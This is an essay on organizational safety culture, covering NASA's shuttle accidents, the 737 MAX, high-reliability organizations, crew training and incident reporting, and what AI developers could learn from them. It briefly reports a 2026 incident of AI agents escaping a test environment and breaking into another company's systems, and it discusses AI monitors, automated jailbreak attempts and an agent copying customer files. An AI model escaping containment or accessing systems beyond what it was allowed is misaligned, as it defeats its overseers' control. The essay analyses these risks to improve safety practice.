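According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle's specifications did not allow foam strikes, yet foam may have come off on every flight. NASA treated damage to the heat tiles as a maintenance matter, budgeted for replacing them, and came to call new strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002, the largest piece yet hit a booster. Managers scheduled the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's.

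Engineers saw film of the strike the day after Columbia's launch, and some asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled that request and apologized to the department because the engineers hadn't used the proper channels. They told another team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures but didn't explain how. Once again the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but this time they couldn't get the pictures they needed to prove it.

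The board rejected Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette because a player knows that the gun may go off, whereas NASA's managers judged one flight at a time and thought each decision was sound.

The close resemblance between the Challenger and Columbia accidents isn't independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the Columbia board's staff and largely wrote the chapter that compares them. The board also reported that booster engineers had written many memos expressing concern before Challenger, but investigators found no similar record about the foam before Columbia. An assessor who judged NASA by its internal complaints would therefore have been reassured in 2002, even though the same method would have raised the alarm in 1985.

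### Why the drift is towards danger

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error, offered a reason why safety standards tend to decline. In a 1997 paper in *Safety Science*, he pictured daily work as a point that moves within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload, and accidents. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy and staff look for easier ways to do it, so both tend to push it towards an accident.

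People notice costs and workload every day, but they usually can't see how near an accident is. Backup systems make the danger harder to see, because nothing happens when someone skips one safeguard and the others hold. A team at an AI company that drops the second review of a test to meet a launch date may never learn that the review mattered, since monitoring still catches most misuse. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter the drift toward an accident only as long as organizations kept pushing them. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and to give people practice in recovering near it.

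The safety researcher Sidney Dekker called this process "drift into failure" in a 2011 book of that name. Each step is small and looks sensible compared with the one before. One of his cases is an Alaska Airlines plane that crashed in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. Over fifteen years or so, the airline had extended the time between greasings of the mechanism from several hundred flying hours to about 2,500.

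The Boeing 737 MAX fits this description in part. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing modified an old design because this was quicker and cheaper than creating a new one and spared airlines the cost of simulator training. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down in rare situations. Over time, its engineers gave MCAS more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor readings led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

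Other parts of the Boeing case look less like drift. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on MCAS, and that Boeing cited the system's success in a military tanker although the two versions differed in important ways. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. A gradual change in what counts as normal doesn't explain a choice to deceive a regulator very well.

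### Four mechanisms applied to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues use Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to argue that AI developers are also structurally inclined to drift. They name four mechanisms, with much better evidence for some than for others.

AI companies certainly face production pressure. The paper makes the stronger claim that the burden of proof at these companies has already shifted to people who urge caution, as it did at NASA. It gives no example of a release decision in which this happened. Of the four works it cites for the claim, three date from 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, so they could at most have predicted the shift.

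As evidence of false assurance from past success, Barkett and colleagues point out that models often pass standard tests and then behave badly in ways the tests weren't designed to detect. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident shows that containment failed, but showing false assurance would require evidence that OpenAI had relaxed its precautions because earlier tests had gone well.

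Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour and chains of command keep warnings from people who could act on them. The main evidence of it at AI developers is that safety researchers have resigned and publicly complained that their companies put products first. But one of them, Jan Leike, was an executive at OpenAI who led its work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). If his superiors heard his concerns and overruled him, the problem was their priorities, and better internal reporting wouldn't have solved it.

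The case is strongest for weak independent oversight. Developers write their own frontier safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have complied, much as Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the regulator. The paper calls this "erosion", but there was never much oversight of AI to erode. Boeing's regulator lost independence over decades, whereas AI companies grew without a comparable regulator, so their weak oversight isn't the result of drift, though it may be just as dangerous.

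Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so all three are disasters. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare. If drift is that common, finding it at an AI company is weaker evidence of what will happen there. For example, if 90% of organizations heading for a disaster showed signs of drift, and so did 60% of the others, finding the signs would raise a 1% risk of disaster to only about 1.5%.

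Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the disaster it predicts, and that resignations and policy changes could also mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. They note that engineers could measure O-ring erosion, but it is often unclear whether strange behaviour in an AI model is a warning at all. They also grant that people in AI think much more about these risks than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness alone is enough.

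### Whether culture explains anything

Some scholars think the concept of culture adds little to these accounts. The reasoning can be circular when an investigator infers a bad culture from an accident and then uses that culture to explain the accident. NASA's "can-do" attitude was seen as a strength while the shuttles were returning safely. Hindsight adds to the problem by making waivers look like symptoms of a bad culture after a crash. Even Todd La Porte, a political scientist who finds the idea useful, called organizational culture a "slippery concept" in *NASA Cultures*.

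Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued that some complex systems make accidents inevitable, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had used culture to explain an exercise of power. In his view, Thiokol's engineers said the launch was unsafe, and their managers overruled them to satisfy a customer. The testimony supports Perrow about the night before the launch. Vaughan's account fits the preceding years better, since Thiokol's engineers had worked out the erosion limits, and even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying at temperatures within past experience.

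The sociologist Susan Silbey argued in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that people who study or manage safety culture often reduce it to the attitudes of individual workers, especially those with the least authority, and so overlook unequal power and conflicting interests. At an AI company, for example, a survey of how carefully junior testers follow procedures would not cover the executive who sets the launch date.

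Explanations based on culture can also leave out budgets. Vaughan criticized the Challenger commission for attributing schedule pressure to NASA alone, although the White House and Congress had set the agency's budget. After Challenger, NASA took on the space station and suffered further cuts, which undid many of its reforms before the Columbia accident. Vaughan's account of culture therefore includes money and hierarchy, and Perrow's complaint applies more to people who use her phrase "normalization of deviance" but leave those out.

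A rival explanation is the "amoral calculator", a company that breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it loses. Some of the Challenger record fits. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was cheapest, although its proposal ranked last of four on design, and in July 1985 Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor. But losing a shuttle would be far worse than waiting for a warmer day, so even purely selfish managers would have waited if they had believed the engineers. The managers must therefore have thought a disaster very unlikely. This matters for the remedy because fines can deter people who know they are taking a risk but do little about people who think there isn't one.

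Drawing on Silbey, Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something to install. Their example is a company that appoints an official critic to argue against each launch. But in experiments, an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent isn't authentic or the rest of the group sees it as a formality. A critic who lacks independence, information or any influence on the decision provides only the appearance of scrutiny.

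### Choosing the signs in advance

The charge of circularity is much weaker if someone writes down the signs of a bad culture before the outcome is known. Something similar happened at NASA. A safety panel told the agency in 1985 to stop treating the shuttle as a routine, "operational" vehicle, and an independent team repeated the criticism in 1999, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted. The first warning came before the Challenger accident and the second before the Columbia accident, though neither was specific enough to count as a prediction.

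A stricter test would use countable signs, such as overdue repairs and bypassed safeguards, both of which preceded the Chernobyl explosion. At an AI developer, an assessor could also count how often the company loosens a safety limit after a model has exceeded it. NASA did badly on all three measures before Challenger, and counting its overdue repairs would also have flagged the foam problem. The assessor could also record who approved each decision and who objected, which would partly address Perrow's and Silbey's criticisms. Assessors would then have to apply the same measures to several companies, including some without incidents, to see whether those that did badly had more trouble later.

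Barkett and colleagues propose a test of this kind for frontier safety frameworks. Revisions should follow new information about danger if companies are learning, but should make the rules more permissive and follow competitors' moves if companies are normalizing. Anyone can try this with the published versions, but a clear answer will be hard to get because rivals now release models so often that almost any revision will come within weeks of a release. In a fair test, people would judge whether each change loosens or tightens the rules without knowing its date, and only then check whether the loosening changes cluster around rivals' launches more than expected by chance.

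## Studies of high-reliability organizations and the comparison with AI labs

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The researchers came to call these high-reliability organizations because they ran dangerous, complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than expected. David Robinson, who has worked at OpenAI, has called for AI labs to run like nuclear plants. Whether AI labs could do so depends on what kept places like Diablo Canyon safe.

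### What the researchers saw

The project started with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use at first because nobody knew enough about such places to ask good questions, so the researchers mostly watched people work. They followed two carriers from training off California to the South China Sea. At Diablo Canyon they spent more than 100 person-days over six months, at all hours.

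*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes aircraft carriers, where chaos might have been expected because the crews were young and mostly inexperienced, and almost everyone left within 40 months. To stop each landing jet, sailors set four cable engines by hand for the plane's weight. Too high a setting can pull the hook off the plane, and too low a setting can let it roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people listened as others repeated the settings, ready to react if anything sounded wrong. By April 1987, the Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a wrong setting. The crew didn't record errors that someone caught in time, so nobody knew how often the listeners had saved a plane.

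Any sailor on deck who saw danger, even the most junior, had a duty to stop flight operations without asking permission. Nobody punished a false alarm, and a correct one often earned public praise. In emergencies, whoever knew most made the decisions, regardless of rank. Training was continuous, and the researchers compared the ship to "one gigantic school". When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the risks to the crew visibly rose.

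La Porte and Thomas (1993) reported in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant set itself stricter standards than its regulator's. They had expected a regulated company to resist its inspectors or do the minimum. Radiation protection staff could halt refuelling immediately, although a reactor at full power earned $2.4 million a day. One manager gave visiting inspectors a list of the plant's four or five worst problems and asked them to check whether the solutions were working.

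The researchers chose all three organizations because they looked successful, and they studied only parts of them. The Enterprise had an excellent landing record but ran onto a rock off San Diego, possibly in part because of an overloaded exercise. Diablo Canyon's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. A visitor to an AI developer's best safety team could similarly be misled about the rest of the company.

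### Five principles

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who joined the Berkeley project, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to condense this kind of research into five principles, which they explain in *Managing the Unexpected*. A small failure at an AI company can illustrate all five. Suppose the software that monitors the company's AI agents stops working for an hour one night, and nothing bad happens.

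Under *preoccupation with failure*, staff treat the lost hour as a possible sign of other weaknesses. Under *reluctance to simplify*, they don't call it a "routine outage" before they know the cause. *Sensitivity to operations* means someone was watching closely enough to notice within minutes. *Commitment to resilience* means the company has a spare monitor and people who can run it. Under *deference to expertise*, which is much like Reason's flexible culture, the engineer who understands the monitor decides whether the agents keep running.

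*High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that the list of five principles omits two things other researchers stress: top managers who put safety first, and a safety executive with real power who doesn't answer to the people in charge of production. Every team at an AI company could follow the five principles while the chief executive sets a launch date that leaves no time for testing. Roberts also complains that "high reliability" has become a marketing label.

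### Perrow's pessimism and Sagan's test

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who objected to Vaughan's account of Challenger, thought that even excellent management couldn't prevent every accident in some systems. His summary of the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, calls a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if it has so little slack that one failure sets off another before anyone can step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards, so such accidents are "normal" even if they are rare. At Three Mile Island in 1979, four failures that operators could easily have handled individually combined to produce misleading readings. The operators responded as they had been trained to, and more than half the core melted.

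Perrow also saw a problem with letting authority move to the front line. People there may be the only ones who understand a strange interaction, but a tightly coupled system needs fast decisions from someone who can see all of it. He knew of no good way to have both, short of redesigning the system. But he didn't think complexity and tight coupling caused every disaster. He blamed Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India on large, avoidable mistakes, so a company can't use his theory to excuse ignoring a broken gauge.

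In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against formerly classified records of US nuclear weapons. The case seemed to favour the optimists, since the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. One clear disagreement was about backups. The Berkeley group thought they made a system safer, while Perrow thought they also made it harder to understand and encouraged people to take risks.

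Sagan found many close calls. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts that when the Cuban missile crisis began in 1962, a missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch. The base put nuclear warheads on its other missiles and then launched the test missile anyway. In 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was a backup to help commanders tell whether the Soviet Union had really attacked if they lost contact with the radar. If its bombs had gone off, commanders could have lost contact with both at once, as they would have in an attack.

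Borrie (2014) reports in *A Limit to Safety* that Sagan concluded that people who expect to manage nuclear weapons safely forever should have to prove it, and not point to "a perfect safety record that never really existed". La Porte replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994) that his group had never claimed that organizations could prevent all accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. That is true of the near misses as a whole, but the Thule accident is harder to interpret as a success for those defences, because the safeguard itself created a new route to disaster. Sagan also found that cover-ups had kept people from learning from some incidents, which is evidence against the hope that organizations doing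 dangerous work reliably learn from their mistakes.

### Why the safe organizations were unusual

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues think both Perrow and the Berkeley group misjudged the systems they discussed. Perrow classed aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents and mining among the less prone, yet airliners rarely crash and mining has always been dangerous. The Berkeley group described the organizations it studied as tightly coupled, although their designers had deliberately made them loosely coupled. Air traffic control keeps planes miles apart and divides the sky into sectors, so there is usually time to correct one controller's mistake.

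The carrier's stop rule also depended on circumstances. A sailor who calls off a landing sends the plane back into a mostly empty sky. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have nearly hit planes taking off from a crossing runway. La Porte himself had written with a colleague that people in the organizations he studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Leveson and colleagues doubt that practices from those organizations will work where people know much less.

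| Condition | The organizations studied | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Air traffic control had changed little in about 30 years | New models replace old ones within months |
| Known failure modes | Staff had decades of experience with the same hazards | Developers discover some abilities and flaws only after release |
| Freedom to put safety before output | Peacetime carriers could delay or cancel flights | Every delay gives rivals an opening |
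| Public money or captive demand | Taxes paid for carriers and controllers, and PG&E's customers had few alternatives | Investors expect growth, and customers can switch |
| Close outside scrutiny | Federal inspectors visited Diablo Canyon constantly | Outsiders see mostly what the company agrees to show |

An AI developer does badly on all five, though some of the differences are not absolute. A 1988 settlement tied PG&E's earnings from Diablo Canyon to the electricity it produced, which put the plant under strong pressure to keep running, yet its radiation staff could still stop work. But PG&E did not risk losing customers to a competitor during a shutdown. Governments could also provide outside scrutiny, as they did for nuclear power, without waiting for the technology to stabilize.

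Stability is harder to provide, and the carriers didn't always have it. After 1946 the Navy replaced propeller planes with jets and straight decks with angled ones, and Rochlin and colleagues note that crews had to learn the new procedures at sea because no manual existed. In 1954 alone, US naval aviation lost 776 aircraft and more than 500 people in accidents. The Berkeley researchers arrived three decades later and saw the results of that learning. The Navy could keep operating after losing hundreds of planes in a year, but society might not get a second chance after a disaster with a very capable AI model.

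AI is also more tightly coupled than air traffic control in one respect. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a method that defeats its safeguards for one user will probably work for millions of others. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that critics often cite such differences as objections to the analogy. Hatz replies that discovering why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself useful.

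### Shipping early, and assuming an adversary

Silicon Valley companies learned to work in nearly the opposite way. Facebook's early motto was "Move fast and break things", and many start-ups release an unfinished product, see what goes wrong and fix it. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment and argues for it on safety grounds.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for introducing increasingly powerful AI gradually, so that people and governments have time to adapt. He also argued that this lets developers learn from many small mistakes and avoid situations in which they have "one shot to get it right". In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected a sudden leap to human-level AI. By 2025 it expected a continuous series of systems, in which the way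 to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 provides some evidence for this. The company had worried especially about political disinformation, but in 2022 it reported that people had misused the model in many ways the company hadn't expected or had thought would be rare, such as spam for dubious medical products. Internal discussion would not have revealed these misuses as clearly.

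The method works when failures show up quickly and the company can undo them. Rochlin's definition of a high-reliability organization, which Roberts reproduces, includes a reluctance to learn by ordinary trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". Altman partly accepted this concern, writing that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. His argument supports small steps but doesn't by itself justify fast ones, because a company that releases a new model before anyone has adapted to the last one loses much of the benefit he described.

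People who protect computers have a different habit, which the security expert Bruce Schneier called the security mindset in a 2008 essay. His example was a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. Most buyers would be surprised that anyone posts ants, but Schneier noticed that the company would send them to any address he wrote on the card.

The carriers' methods deal mainly with honest mistakes, since in peacetime nobody on board was trying to set the cables wrongly. If an AI model's safeguards fail at random on one harmful request in a million, an ordinary user will almost never encounter a failure, but someone who automates a million independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A good attacker will do better by learning from each failed attempt.

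In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, distinguished people who block each attack they can imagine from people who redesign a system so that its safety depends on fewer assumptions. The first group might hide and encrypt the file of users' passwords, while the second would store only scrambled versions that can't easily be turned back into passwords, so that a thief gains much less from the file. Yudkowsky wants the second kind of thinking for advanced AI because a capable model might find routes that its developers never considered.

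Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that most engineering isn't like computer security, and that a model in training isn't an enemy looking for holes unless training makes it one. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that every model is hostile, but a weak one to using the security mindset against thieves and malicious users, who certainly exist. But nobody yet knows how to redesign a large AI model as neatly as a password file, so for now developers mostly have to block attacks one at a time.

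### Fast software teams are often reliable too

Research on ordinary software supports the fast approach more than a safety engineer might expect. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports results from their DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) survey programme, based on more than 23,000 responses. They measured how often teams released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes failed and how quickly teams restored service. In 2017 the best teams released code 46 times as often as the worst and recovered from failures 170 times as fast, and their changes failed a fifth as often. Teams with a generative culture, in Westrum's sense, also did better.

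Software teams that release more often also tend to be more reliable, probably because frequent releases are small. When one goes wrong, engineers can tell which change caused the problem and reverse it. But the evidence comes from people's reports about their own teams, and the pattern doesn't always hold. In DORA's 2024 survey, the group with the second-fastest releases had a failure rate of about 20%, twice that of the next-fastest group.

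These findings probably apply to much of what an AI developer does, such as repairing its app or updating the filters around a model, but they don't extend easily to rare, irreversible harm. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year and 5% of them fail. It has about 50 failures a year to learn from. If one change in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, the team has about a 60% chance of working for five years without one, and its DORA figures could look excellent throughout. If it makes changes twice as fast and each is as risky as before, a catastrophe will happen in half the time on average.

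A new model isn't a small change either, because training can alter its behaviour almost everywhere at once. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large model as a single component hides the vast number of inputs and human choices that went into it. A company can switch its users back to the old model within hours, but it can't recover stolen weights or take back weapon instructions the model has already given someone.

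### What an AI lab could copy

Some of the carriers' and Diablo Canyon's practices would take an AI developer little time to adopt. It could let any employee pause a launch or a training run, review the decision afterwards, and thank people for honest false alarms. Leveson's point about landings suggests that employees should use this power only to move to a safer state. Pausing a launch is nearly always safe, but pausing an urgent security repair may not be. A developer could also give outside evaluators a list of its worst known problems, and rehearse what staff would do if someone stole a model or an agent escaped its controls. Rapid hiring is not a good reason to skip such drills, since the carriers trained crews that turned over almost completely every 40 months.

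Independent checks could also transfer to AI labs, if their errors are unrelated. Two monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous actions will then together miss one in 10,000. If both are copies of the same AI model with the same blind spots, they may still miss nearly one in 100.

Other practices depend on time. A carrier fresh from the shipyard spends many weeks handling single aircraft and many more gradually increasing the traffic before it deploys. An AI developer could similarly start a new model with a few users and limited access to other computers, then expand both as staff learn how it fails. The developer would need a schedule that can slip when staff learn something worrying. It would also need spare people and computing power, because staff who are already building the next model can't study the current one properly. A developer could probably add a few weeks to each model's schedule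 even if its rivals didn't. Waiting until its staff understood a model as well as air traffic controllers understand their work could take years, and a company couldn't keep that up for long unless its rivals slowed down as well.

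## Programmes to improve safety culture in aviation and research laboratories

Airlines deliberately set out to change their safety habits starting around 1980, whereas aircraft carrier crews had developed theirs over decades. Researchers have since tried to measure whether such efforts work, first among pilots and later in hospitals. Research laboratories started later and have shown fewer results, but their staff have more in common with AI researchers than pilots do.

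### Two accidents and a course for captains

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain had started his take-off without clearance while a Pan Am plane was still on the runway. His flight engineer had heard Pan Am on the radio and asked, "Did he not clear the runway", according to the Museum of Flight's *The World's Worst Aircraft Disaster*. The captain replied emphatically that it had and continued the take-off, according to the *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation. The Spanish investigators thought time pressure might have played a part. Dutch rules strictly limited crews' working hours to keep tired pilots from flying, and the captain knew that a longer delay might force him to interrupt the flight.

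The following year, on 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 noticed a problem with the landing gear as they approached Portland, Oregon. The gear was in fact down, but the captain circled for about an hour while the crew checked it and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The plane then ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

According to the NTSB (1979), the US agency that investigates air accidents, the United crew had 5,000 pounds of fuel left at about 5:49 p.m. and were burning about 220 pounds a minute, enough for roughly 23 minutes. The captain planned to land at 6:05 with 4,000 pounds, but at that rate only about 1,500 would have been left. The flight engineer warned him that another fifteen minutes would "run us low on fuel here". The first officer made several indirect remarks but didn't state his view plainly until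 an engine had stopped. United's manual already told crew members to alert the captain immediately to any departure from safe practice. The NTSB recommended teaching captains to involve their crews in decisions and crews to be assertive.

NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began the first comprehensive US training programme in 1981. Such training became known as crew resource management (CRM), which means making good use of everyone and everything available to fly safely. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) recounts that United modelled its course on seminars for corporate managers and many early courses used games such as "Lost on the Moon". Some pilots called the training "charm school". Later courses dealt with real cockpit situations, which crews practised in simulators, and several airlines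 added the desired behaviour to their checklists.

One common method teaches juniors to challenge a captain in four steps: probe, alert, challenge, emergency. Using it, the first officer of Flight 173 could have asked how long the fuel would last, then told the captain it would run out at about 6:12, then told him to turn towards the airport at once. If the captain still did nothing, the first officer would have declared an emergency or taken control. Agreeing on the steps in advance makes it easier for the junior to speak up, because both people know the challenge isn't rudeness.

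### Better behaviour, and perhaps fewer accidents

Evaluators usually ask whether trainees liked the course, whether they learned anything, whether they behaved differently at work, and whether the organization became safer. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training in aviation and found generally good results on the first three questions. A follow-up, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 accounts, including some from medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed. Neither review could establish whether the training had improved safety. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) found little recent research that would answer that question, although the law now requires the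 training for flight and cabin crew.

The main difficulty in judging whether crew resource management (CRM) training prevents accidents is that airliners rarely crash. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one fatal accident per million flights, or about five in ten years. If it introduced CRM and then had only two in the next ten years, the training would appear to have worked, but there would be about a 12% chance of two or fewer even if it had no effect. Flying has become much safer since 1980, but navigation, engines and warning systems have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much CRM contributed.

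Helmreich and colleagues preferred to send observers on ordinary flights, because crews who coordinate well during a test may not do so on a normal day. These observations showed that behaviour improved where the training included simulator practice and regular refreshers. But when the researchers surveyed pilots several years later, acceptance of the basic ideas had declined, even with refreshers. Every airline also had a few pilots who rejected CRM altogether, and remedial courses did little for them. Courses bought from another airline had less effect than those an airline developed for its own operations, so an AI company would probably have to write its own. The bought courses did especially badly abroad, where juniors were sometimes much more reluctant to question a superior.

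Hospitals offer a better test because far more patients die than airline passengers. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies from acute care. Training improved behaviour by 1.25 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 89% of untrained people. It improved attitudes by only 0.22 standard deviations, which would put them ahead of about 59%. This is some evidence against the view that a company has to change what people believe before they will act differently. There was not enough evidence to show that the training benefited patients or had a lasting effect.

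Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016) reached a more positive conclusion in *Saving Lives*, a larger analysis of team training in healthcare. They found benefits at every level, including results for patients. Infection Control Today's *Team-Trained Healthcare Staff Can Reduce Patient Deaths by 15 Percent* also reported a 19% fall in errors. These averages depend on the quality of the underlying studies, and two of the better-known individual studies had conflicting results.

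*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had received team training with 34 that were still waiting for it. Hospitals in the programme closed their operating rooms for a day so that whole teams could attend, introduced briefings with checklists, and received coaching calls for a year. Surgical death rates fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others. But the trained hospitals had started with more deaths, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups ended at 14. Hospitals with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, and the training was not assigned at random. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching similar hospitals, and the trained ones still improved more. They also found that deaths fell further the longer a hospital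 had been in the programme.

The other study, *Crew resource management training in the intensive care unit* (Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2016), tested a two-day classroom course in Dutch intensive care by comparing three trained units with three matched untrained ones. Staff were very positive about the course and reported that they behaved better afterwards, but observers saw no change in how they communicated, and patients did no better. Scores for patient safety culture rose in both the trained and untrained units. This is a problem for studies such as *Cultural Transformation After Implementation of Crew Resource Management*, which credits the training with better scores on 10 of 12 measures of a hospital's culture, based on surveys taken before it and about two years later.

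The difference between the two hospital programmes suggests that practice, checklists and follow-up matter more than classroom teaching. Pollitt and colleagues, some of whom are airline captains and CRM trainers, report complaints that airlines increasingly reduce the training to a "checkbox" exercise of lectures and online modules. An AI company in a hurry would be tempted to buy this kind of training.

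### A place to send the report

A crew can only correct the mistakes it notices on its own flight. NASA (2021) recounts how, in 1974, a United crew and air traffic control misunderstood each other, and the plane narrowly missed a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA plane hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board.

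The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in 1976, lets pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else confidentially report a mistake or a hazard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but the reports go instead to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. AOPA, an association of private pilots, calls this a buffer between the people who report problems and the people who enforce aviation rules.

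In return, the FAA gives up some of its power to punish. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
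- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA also can't use the reports as evidence when it enforces its rules, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA's *Business Rules* for the system say that NASA passes any report of a crime to the FAA and the Justice Department, and any report of an accident to the NTSB. The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so an airline can still discipline a pilot. However, the airline shouldn't learn who wrote the report.

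Two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of reporting, removes other identifying details, and eventually destroys the original. The system's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the system had received a million reports without ever breaching a reporter's confidentiality. The system has sent more than 7,000 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard, and its director credits it with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

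The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It fell from about 108,000 in 2019 to 66,000 in 2020, mainly because the pandemic grounded so many planes, and recovered to 106,000 in 2023. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, and less than 20% of reports enter the searchable database. The system is good for finding hazards that nobody had thought to look for, but it can't show whether aviation is getting safer.

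### Who deserves punishment

Inside a company, the equivalent of the FAA's waiver is the just culture that James Reason described, which needs a way to tell honest errors from reckless conduct. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who wrote a 2001 guide to just culture for hospital executives, later sorted conduct into three classes. In an honest error, someone does something they didn't intend. In risky behaviour, they choose a shortcut whose danger they don't see or wrongly think is justified. In recklessness, they go ahead knowing that the danger is serious and unjustified.

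Suppose an engineer at an AI company switches off an alert that warns when an AI agent opens files it has no reason to touch. The alert stays off all night. The right response depends on why the engineer did it:

| What happened | Class of conduct | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| He meant to switch off a duplicate alert and chose the wrong one from a list of similar names | Honest error | Support him and change the names |
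| The alert had given 200 false alarms that evening, and he assumed the next one would be false too | Risky behaviour | Coach him, and repair the alert |
| He knew the agent was copying customers' files, but wanted the job to finish before a demonstration | Recklessness | Discipline him |

The substitution test helps with the middle case. A manager asks several engineers with similar training what they would have done at that hour with the same information. Ideally, the manager doesn't tell them how the night ended, since people judge the same decision more harshly after a bad outcome. If most of them would have switched off the alert too, punishing this engineer would achieve little, because the next one on duty would do the same.

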